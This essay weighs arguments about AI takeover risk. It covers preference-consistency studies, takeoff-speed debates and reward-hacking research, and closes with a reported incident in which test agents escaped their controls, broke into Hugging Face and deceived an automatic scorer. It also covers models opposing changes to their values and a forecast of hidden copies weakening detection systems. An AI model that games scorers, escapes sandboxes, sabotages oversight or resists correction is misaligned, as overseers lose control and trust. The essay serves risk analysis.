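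Marks and colleagues can also answer most objections to their theory. When a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9, a mistake few competent humans would make, they suggest that the network was trying to portray a human-like Assistant but lacked the ability. This may be right, but Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for the same kind of flexibility. Marks and colleagues do say what would count against their theory, such as text that serves some purpose other than portraying a character. They also admit that they don't know how complete the theory is, or whether it will hold after much longer periods of reinforcement learning.

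### Consistent preferences

An agent can maximize something only if its preferences are consistent, unlike those of Omohundro's traveller, who pays to go round in circles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave 23 models many pairs of these events and asked which event in each pair they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question several times with the events in both orders, so that a model that always chose the first option would be counted as indifferent.

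To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the value a model assigns to an event *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. When one set of numbers predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are consistent.

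Larger models fitted this description better. If a model chose at random, its preferences among any three events would form a circle, with each preferred to the next, 25 per cent of the time (2 of the 8 possible sets of answers). The largest models' preferences did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its outcomes, as a maximizer of expected utility would. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option to which they assigned the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

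These results are the strongest experimental evidence against the claim that language models show no sign of maximizing, but they test only part of that claim. Consistent rankings would let a model maximize something, but they don't show that it is trying to. A person could likewise rank 500 holiday destinations consistently and never give up a day's work to visit their favourite. Even in the freer test, models chose something other than their own favourite up to 40% of the time. The test also measured only what models said they would do, without requiring them to give anything up.

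The experiment also provides evidence about whether models have alien goals. Larger models had more similar preferences, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because their training text overlaps, which fits the imitation argument. The largest models also discounted future money unevenly, as people do, and most of them preferred not to gain power by force. But GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed. People can also be selfish, favour some nations over others and be attached to their own values, but these traits would be dangerous in a powerful AI.

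### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about consistency. They ask whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time. They separate the two with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

If one archer's arrows always land 3 centimetres to the left of the target, and another's land 3 centimetres to the left or right equally often, both have an average squared error of 9 square centimetres. The error is all bias for the first archer and all variance for the second. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first archer and 1 for the second.

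The researchers normally gave each model every question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because long attempts at a question were about as accurate as short attempts at the same question but clearly more incoherent.

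Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest, where they may have been less coherent. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The paper predicts that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

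This is good evidence that the tested models were poor at consistent action over long tasks, which any takeover would require. The prediction about advanced AI is much less secure. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 5 to 1 and variance from 5 to 4, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, that variance of 4 becomes 0.25, and incoherence falls to 20 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with o4-mini, but note that an AI acting in the world can't usually undo an action and try again. But it could draw up many plans and compare them before acting.

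Bias in these tests also doesn't amount to an alien goal, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has a misconception. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers and believe that training had rewarded the right thing. The older writers worried most about cases where training rewards the wrong thing, and in those cases Hägele and colleagues expect consistent error to dominate as models become more capable.

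They also argue that systems that optimize a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect an AI to become one without great effort. This argument has the same weakness as the one based on a random draw of goals, because training doesn't pick systems at random. It reliably produces systems that write grammatical English, which are also vanishingly rare.

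The two papers conflict partly because they measure different things. If a model chooses a parrot over another outcome in seven of ten trials, Mazeika and colleagues record that it prefers the parrot. In the other paper, the remaining three trials would count as variance. A model can have a stable ranking on average and still act erratically in any one trial, as many people do. The papers disagree more about future models, because larger models had more consistent preferences but not more consistent errors on the hardest tasks. Neither paper tested maximizing more directly by letting a model act freely for weeks and checking whether it kept steering towards the same result.

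### Danger without foreign goals

Barnett and colleagues suggest that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. One commenter on their essay replied that alien preferences are irrelevant, because a single superintelligent human would probably also cause a disaster by pursuing preferences that others don't share. S.K. adds that if AIs had exactly our drives, keeping them safe might be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism would have been. A lone human genius would need help from many people before he could do without the rest of humanity, whereas an AI might get that help from its own copies.

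An essay in AI Frontiers rejects the paperclip story but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that people fight over scarce resources even when they understand one another, and that AIs with ordinary wants would compete with humans for the same things. Whether they cooperated or fought would depend partly on what each side expected the other to do. The essay therefore proposes letting sufficiently capable AIs own property, make contracts and go to court, so that they have something to lose from a conflict. AIs have already shown human-like greed in tests. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profits, fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations.

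Alien goals don't guarantee disaster either. An AI that pursued such goals only mildly might never find a takeover worth the risk. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such an AI could be reliable enough, but says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on one that is smarter than humans.

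## Sudden takeoff from a seed AI

An AI's bad goals are most dangerous if it can act on them before anyone has time to correct it. In the seed AI story nobody has that time, because the program goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days or weeks. Steven Byrnes defends much of this story in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), but he reports that most AI safety researchers now consider it extremely unlikely or already disproved. Whether they are right depends on which part of the story they mean, because it combines five claims:

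1. Human-level intelligence needs little computing power.
2. A small group builds it first.
3. Earlier AI systems have little effect on the economy.
4. Once the program can improve itself, it does so very quickly.
5. The improved system gains a decisive lead, so nobody else has anything that could stop it.

The claims support one another. If a program needs few chips, a small group can afford to build it, and if it improves quickly, it has little time to affect the economy first. But an expensive system could also improve itself suddenly, so one claim could be false even if another is true.

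### Tools that improve tools

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the scenario in a long series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from Astral Codex Ten, he thought many people would produce inventions that built on one another over decades or centuries.

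Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve the set again, and keeps the results private until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team hugely productive, even at making tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because effective tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community.

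Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking would be different. Engelbart's software helped his engineers but left their brains as they were, whereas the AI would improve the very thing that does the improving. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Without reinvestment, the total return *y* grows in a straight line, *y* = *m* × *t*. With reinvestment, growth depends on what has already accumulated:

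d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*, so *y* = e^(*mt*)

If *m* is 0.1 a year, fifty years without reinvestment give a return of 5, while fifty years with reinvestment multiply the starting amount by about 148. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would either run out quickly or explode, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

He also thought that extra hardware could set off an intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then rents computers or breaks into badly protected ones, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement would run on the larger system. Five years is still not sudden, so most of the takeoff's speed would have to come from the improvements themselves.

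Hanson found the last step of the story just as hard to accept. A week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by post would have to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky answered that the molecular machinery in living cells already copies itself, so a few proteins might be enough to start with. Neither could measure how fast the returns on self-improvement diminish. Yudkowsky still called this "an open problem" in the closing chapter of his 2013 technical report on the subject.

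### Prototypes and profits

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) tried to turn the disagreement into predictions. Christiano defined a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and he gave 3 to 4 per cent as normal. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay normal until everyone suddenly died.

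Christiano's main argument is that weaker but very useful AIs should come before one that could take over the world, because investors look for profitable opportunities. If someone could raise a certain sum to build an AI capable of takeover, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, built a weaker AI that transformed the world, and made enormous profits. Similarly, if one system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier one could probably have done so in a month, and would have escaped control first.

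Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary parts may have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. He also gave the example of a nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion. He expected self-improvement to have a similar threshold.

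Christiano answered that human researchers are already improving AI. An AI that would need a century to double its own abilities adds almost nothing to their work. AI becomes important when it can improve AI about as fast as the researchers can, and at that point the doubling time is closer to a year than to ten seconds. This is a good reason to expect acceleration to begin gradually, because companies can use AI for part of their research long before it can do all of it.

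An acceleration that starts gradually may not stay gradual. Christiano suggested that AI might double the speed of AI research, double it again after another six months, and again three months later. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit within a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). The end of this takeoff would be almost as abrupt as the takeoff Yudkowsky expects, but people would have seen AI transform research and industry beforehand.

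### Computing power and the size of the group

In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". Language models have needed vastly more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. That could power about 47 million human brains, which use about 20 watts each.

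The brain is also the best evidence that intelligence could need few resources, because it runs on very little power. The resources that language models require are strong evidence of what the first widely capable AI needed, but much weaker evidence of the minimum that such an AI could need. Byrnes expects a later, more brain-like design to need only a single gaming chip.

The claim about small groups has held up slightly better, but only in a modified form. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, came from about 15 people at DeepMind. Many companies were investing in software at the time, but no other team of that size with similar hardware was attempting quite the same thing. A small team could make the decisive discovery in the same way today, but it would probably need a large company's computers to use it, which would make its situation very different from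 that of a few programmers whom nobody is watching.

Investment provides a clearer test, because Christiano predicted how it would grow. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected this to reach something like trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view. By the end of the exchange, he allowed that a trillion dollars might go into AI while the decisive system was "a weird prototype off to one side".

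Spending has since risen enormously. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned 77 per cent more capital spending for 2026 than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. The two years together come to more than $1.1 trillion. This total doesn't strictly fulfil Christiano's prediction, because some of the money is for things other than AI, and buildings and chips are not research. But it is still far closer to his view than to Yudkowsky's first response.

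### Revenue before superintelligence

Yudkowsky expected little economic effect mainly because of government regulation. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time goes into getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed one in an hour would therefore add almost nothing to economic growth, and an AI that could build houses would face the same planning rules as human builders. Christiano thought the whole world was unlikely to block improvements in factories, robots, solar panels and everything else.

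AI companies have mostly avoided this obstacle by selling software. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025*. Anthropic's was above $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026).

This is much more than one would expect if AI stayed in the laboratory until the end. But Yudkowsky had allowed for some of it. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex, OpenAI's programming model. He also said he would be only mildly surprised if, after ten years without general AI, AI companions had become a hundred-billion-dollar industry.

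More specifically, Christiano guessed that Codex's revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. OpenAI's total revenue more than tripled in one year, so AI revenue as a whole has grown faster than he guessed for Codex. He was right that revenue would grow, but growth this fast leaves less time between useful AI and dangerous AI than annual doubling would.

The test that Christiano considered most important is still unresolved. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, and Anthropic's revenue is less than a thousandth of that. World output is not yet growing at anything like the rate needed to double in four years. If a takeover happened now, Yudkowsky would have been right that ordinary growth would continue until then, even though he underestimated the AI industry.

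### How far investment counts against a sudden takeoff

In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research disagrees that anything has falsified the sudden, local takeoff. But he shifts the odds towards the gradual view by a factor of about two, because it predicted the massive investment that has happened. The sudden view predicted almost nothing about investment, apart from Yudkowsky's own expectation of little economic effect.

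Massive investment in AI somewhat lowers the probability of a theory that doesn't predict how much will be invested, because such a theory has to allow for small sums as well as large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that massive investment had an 80 per cent chance under the gradual view and a 40 per cent chance under the sudden one. If these are the only two possibilities, someone who began with 50 per cent confidence in a sudden takeoff should now have 33 per cent, and someone who began with 90 per cent should still have 82 per cent. As Greenblatt says, the evidence makes little difference to anyone who was already very confident in a sudden takeoff.

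The factor of two depends on which of Yudkowsky's beliefs the theory includes. If the theory includes his belief that regulation would keep AI from making much money, the evidence against it is stronger. But someone can reject that belief and still think that an AI will one day improve itself within a week. If the theory covers only self-improvement, the factor should be closer to one, the value at which the evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

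*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* goes much further, arguing that rival theories, including Hanson's, have made substantially better predictions, so Yudkowsky's whole account of doom now has a low probability. Lowering a theory's probability from 50 to 5 per cent requires evidence that favours its rivals by a factor of 19. Greenblatt estimates that investment supplies a factor of two, so reaching 19 would take three or four more independent pieces of evidence of about the same strength. The high cost of training may be one, but it is partly why companies invest so much, so the two aren't fully independent.

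Greenblatt puts the probability of the original scenario at about 3 per cent. He defines it as a small team using less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips to take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gives about 10 per cent to a new idea producing at least two years' worth of progress at once before AI can fully automate AI research. The second scenario isn't limited to small teams or cheap hardware, which helps explain why he considers it more likely.

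### A decisive lead

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would determine whether one project could dominate the rest. Hanson listed factors that affect the gap between competitors. The gap widens if success depends on a few crucial choices or if each victory brings resources that help win the next, and it narrows if competitors can learn about one another's work, share technical standards, or depend on one another for supplies. Yudkowsky accepted every factor Hanson listed and added some of his own. The most important was how quickly a project can turn what it produces into further improvement.

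So far, the factors that narrow the gap have been stronger. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, a company's ranking of AI models. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A developer whose model can lose first place within weeks doesn't have the kind of lead that the seed AI story requires.

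This evidence has two weaknesses. Rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a much better one that it uses only internally. Measuring a lead only in months is also misleading. Suppose two companies are four months apart, and then AI makes research ten times as fast at both. If they remain four months apart, the leader will be ahead by as much progress as used to take 40 months. That lead might be enough to disable a rival's systems, or to design weapons that the rival couldn't counter.

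Competition doesn't always remove a lead, either. In 2021 Christiano predicted that Nvidia would lose its advantage in AI chips and the high prices that came with it. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026) reports that the company's data centre revenue was $89 billion in the three months to July 2026. Revenue doesn't directly measure Nvidia's technical lead or profit margin, but a figure this high would be surprising if rivals had caught up. A lead in AI may be easier to lose, though, because developers can copy many new training methods within months, while chip factories take years to build.

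### When improvement speeds up improvement

Of the five claims, fast self-improvement depends least on the others, because a large company could start the process with expensive language models. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, examine when the added research outweighs the growing difficulty. Progress accelerates if each doubling of software quality takes less than a doubling of research effort.

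In a simple version, AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of its software doubles the amount of research it does each month. Let *c* be the effort that one doubling requires, divided by the effort that the previous doubling required. If *t*₁ is the time the first doubling takes, the time for doubling number *n* is

*t*ₙ = *t*₁ × (*c*/2)ⁿ⁻¹

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *c* is below 2, and more time if *c* is above 2. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

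| Effort compared with the previous doubling (*c*) | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.9 times | 11.4 months | 8 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 33 years |

A gradual takeoff is less of a coincidence than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. He was right that perfectly steady growth requires one exact value, which is 2 in this model, but a takeoff can be gradual without being perfectly steady. At 1.9, progress accelerates, yet software takes eight years to become about a thousand times better.

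A sudden takeoff needs a short first doubling as well as a low *c*. If *c* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a month instead of a year, ten doublings take less than four months. In reality the process would eventually stop, because no program can get unlimited work out of a chip.

The need for experiments could prevent the acceleration altogether. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and better software doesn't create more chips. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of the number of AI researchers multiplied by the number of chips. Doubling the researchers then multiplies effort by only √2, about 1.41. Progress accelerates only if *c* is below 1.41, so at 1.5 each doubling now takes about 6 per cent longer than the last. But better software could reduce the compute each experiment needs, and skilled researchers may need fewer experiments.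 The square root is also an assumption, and a modest change to it can make progress accelerate explosively instead of slowing down.

It is also unclear how much more capable an AI becomes when its software improves. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) examines this for AI that already matches the best humans. "Effective compute" counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Greenblatt estimated in his comment on Byrnes's essay that a tenfold increase currently raises a language model's performance by about one standard deviation on the scale of human ability. Ten doublings are about three tenfold increases, so they would add three standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average person and the best in 700. But he could easily imagine each tenfold increase coming to add four to six standard deviations. Ten doublings would then add 12 to 18, far beyond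 the human range. Ability could therefore take off suddenly even if software improved at a constant rate.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much of their research AI does. The share that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, by the company's own rating, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. That is a very fast rise in automation, but a much smaller rise in speed. If AI finished a share *a* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would become faster by a factor of

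1 / (1 − *a*)

If AI does 26 per cent of the work, the speed-up is only a factor of 1.35. It rises to 2 when AI does half of the work and 10 when it does 90 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because AI can also help with work that people lead, or lower, because people have to supervise the work that Claude leads.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research speed. METR's later estimate that progress had doubled doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since research could have sped up in the meantime, or the true figure could be near the bottom of METR's wide range. But even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that each speedup leads to another, because AI could double the speed of research once and then add nothing more. To show that, researchers would have to find that the gains lead to further gains of similar size without a matching increase in staff or chips. This is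 hard to establish because AI companies have been adding chips so quickly.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study. Help Net Security notes in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. As long as the agents depend on people in these ways, the speed of the staff limits the speed of research, however many copies of the intern OpenAI runs.

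The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he finds that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat. If he is right, models have been getting better at the parts of research that are easy to specify and check, such as writing code, but not at the other work needed to automate AI research fully. Flat results now don't rule out a later jump, though, because in the model of partial automation most of the speedup comes when AI takes over the last tasks that people were slowing down.

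In a paper published the same month, more than 20 researchers considered how soon that might happen. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026), some of their tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year. Neither date is evidence that progress will then explode, because each doubling could be harder than the one before even if AI did all the research.

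The evidence therefore counts most against the version of sudden takeoff in which a few programmers with ordinary computers surprise a world that has barely used AI. That version could be right only if a very different kind of AI overtook language models, which is why Byrnes bases his defence on one.

The evidence counts much less against a sudden takeoff inside a company that already has leading models and huge data centres. Its AI could take over the remaining research tasks and improve itself within months, leaving close rivals far behind. Greenblatt thinks the original scenario is very improbable, but still expects a takeoff lasting between six months and a few years. Governments would at least know which companies and data centres to watch, which they couldn't have known about a program in a basement, but they might still have only months to act.

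## Takeover by later systems, and how far today's evidence applies to them

No language model can take over the world yet, so observations of today's models are only indirect evidence about a takeover. They are good evidence to the extent that the systems able to take over will resemble today's models. The resemblance could be weak if developers train language models so heavily for results that little remains of what the models learned from human writing, or if the first system able to take over isn't a language model at all.

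### An assessment from 2024

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared the models of the time with what earlier writers thought a takeover would require. He listed six capabilities: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and economic productivity. A seventh requirement was a goal that would lead the AI to use these capabilities catastrophically. In simplified form, his model of the risk is

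P(catastrophe) = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe | able to take over)

He thought the probability that current models could take over was low, "perhaps very low". They fell furthest short in planning. GPT-4, for example, struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, even with a hint about which pattern to use. Models did best at manipulation and economic productivity, but they often made up facts, and the companies selling them lost money.

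Baum was less sure about goals. If a model's goal is to find the best next word, it could in theory turn the whole world into machinery for predicting text. A model that only recognizes patterns in text may have no concept of a world to take over, but such a model would probably also be unable to take over. The two probabilities in his formula are therefore linked, because understanding the world makes a model more capable and also widens the range of goals it can have.

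Much of Baum's assessment is out of date. He wrote that he would worry much more if language models did most of the leading research on language models, and Anthropic now rates Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's own research on them. Models have progressed from tasks that take a person a few minutes to tasks that take more than a working day. In 2024, people used models as hacking tools, and Baum thought models would need further abilities to hack on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

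Baum advised governments to watch for such changes and to act more forcefully if warning signs appeared. Several of the signs he listed have now appeared. They don't amount to an ability to defeat an army or run an economy without people, but we can no longer take much reassurance from weak capabilities when we think about the next few generations of models. The risk from those models now depends more on what they will aim at, and the main reassuring evidence about that is that current models are friendly.

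### How doubt about the resemblance weakens the evidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that later systems will be dangerous, meaning that they would take over if they could. If today's evidence carries over to those systems, friendly models are surprising in a dangerous world, and this person gives them a likelihood of 0.1. If it doesn't carry over, today's models would be friendly whatever came later, so the likelihood is 1. With a 50 per cent chance that the evidence carries over, the average is

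0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

Suppose also that current models would certainly be friendly if later systems were safe. All these numbers are invented.

| Chance that today's evidence carries over | Likelihood of friendly models if later systems are dangerous | Probability of danger after seeing friendly models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 35% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 16% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 9% |

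If later systems were certain to resemble current models, the observation would cut the probability of danger from 50 to 9 per cent. With only a 50 per cent chance of resemblance, it cuts the probability to 35 per cent. More evidence of the same kind hardly helps. Even if researchers proved that current models were completely friendly, the probability of danger would still be 33 per cent, because later systems might not resemble them. Researchers would learn more by finding out whether the resemblance holds.

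As with the seed AI story, anyone who discounts evidence from friendly models for this reason would normally have to discount evidence from hostile ones too. They can consistently treat the two differently only if good and bad behaviour have different causes and one of those causes will matter more in later systems.

### Training for results

Steven Byrnes believes they do have different causes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he agrees that Claude seems basically nice and that this is a reason to feel better about current models. He attributes the niceness to pretraining, which turns observations directly into behaviour. A network that has learned which word people write in some context will write that word itself. Humans don't learn this way. Someone who sees a person skateboarding will try it only if they want to, and may avoid it if they despise the skateboarder. Kindness in human writing is rarely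 the first step of a scheme, so the kindness a model copies from it rarely is either.

Byrnes estimates that about 99 per cent of a current model's skill comes from imitation. In an example that he calls somewhat made up, an untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of producing the proof of a difficult theorem. The probability rises to 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human approval, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and the later stages double it about 8 times, so by this measure pretraining supplies 95 per cent of the improvement.

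A few doublings in how often a model does something can still change its character. If a pretrained model would cheat on 0.1 per cent of its tasks, doubling that rate eight times would make it cheat on about a quarter of them.

Byrnes expects training for results to do this kind of damage. He divides a model's behaviour into lasting kindness, treacherous kindness that ends in betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as rudeness and nonsense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these make up 60, 2 and 38 per cent of behaviour after pretraining. Training on human approval removes the rudeness and nonsense but can't distinguish the two kinds of kindness, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1 and the treacherous kind makes up about 3 per cent of what remains. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever gets results. If this makes treacherous kindness ten times as common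 relative to lasting kindness, the ratio falls to 3 to 1 and the treacherous kind makes up 25 per cent.

The conclusion depends on the factor of ten, which nobody has measured. Byrnes cites users who find that reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. He also notes that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. Developers can presumably fix those bugs, but he doubts that they can remove the effect completely.

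### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a system scores well in a way its developers didn't intend. In an old example, a program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking in large models is more than a collection of separate bugs, because these models can reason about how people evaluate them. It also cites evidence that a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may misbehave on others.

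In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with fictional attackers. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Training on human approval then made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but not always when it worked as an agent.

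The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. A drive to score well can't easily explain this, because the model earned the same rewards with or without permission. The persona selection model explains it better, because cheating with permission, like writing insecure code that a user asked for, isn't a sign of a bad character.

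Training for results could therefore make later systems dangerous by selecting a bad character or by strengthening the drive to score well. Telling a system it may cheat helps with the character but doesn't weaken the drive. The experiment also made cheating unusually likely, because the researchers had described the cheats in advance and chosen tasks they knew were vulnerable.

### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

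Agents trained for results caused a real incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models escaped the controls that kept them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

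METR and Redwood Research investigated why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that most of the attacking agents were looking for information that would help them deceive an automatic scorer. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their tests, but they expected the scorer to check that they had used the intended method. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

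Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats this as a return of the older worry about AI that pursues a goal by any means. Early language models could answer questions but not carry out long tasks, so companies added training in coding, hacking and game-playing. The essay argues that this training gives a model goals based on success: to complete its current task, to repeat the kinds of action that have worked before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general.

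The attack fits Omohundro's account of instrumental goals well. The agents had the harmless-sounding goal of passing a test, and they broke into Hugging Face because it might have had useful information. Nobody gave them an interest in the company, just as nobody gives Omohundro's chess robot an interest in acquiring computers.

Other details fit the classic picture less well. Some agents risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something, and others pressed them to take that risk in what Cotra calls "a very human way". Agents also helped one another when doing so didn't help with their own task. A machine that maximized its own score would have let others take the risks. The agents may have been pursuing the group's success instead, or they may have picked up these habits from human writing about teamwork.

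The agents don't appear to have been hiding a long-term plan either. Soon after the attack, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of scheming or of attempts to mislead users. But the later investigation found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but a human investigator might have had to rely on the same transcripts.

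Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes a more sceptical expert, Buckley, who blames the test's designers for measuring only success, relaxing the security and underestimating the models. He says that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". He may be right about that, but they still did serious harm.

The classic picture fits the evidence less well than a newer one, in which systems have many human habits and try to get high scores. Such a system has less reason to take over the world than a paperclip maximizer does, because its score is settled when its task ends. It would have more reason if its tasks lasted for months, or if it expected people to discover that it had cheated and lower its score.

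Cotra is more alarmed. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company. Those copies could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them and gradually gain control of the company's research. A reader objected that most means of seizing power by force wouldn't exist that soon, but her six-month forecast covered only the hidden copies. Her "halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps are.

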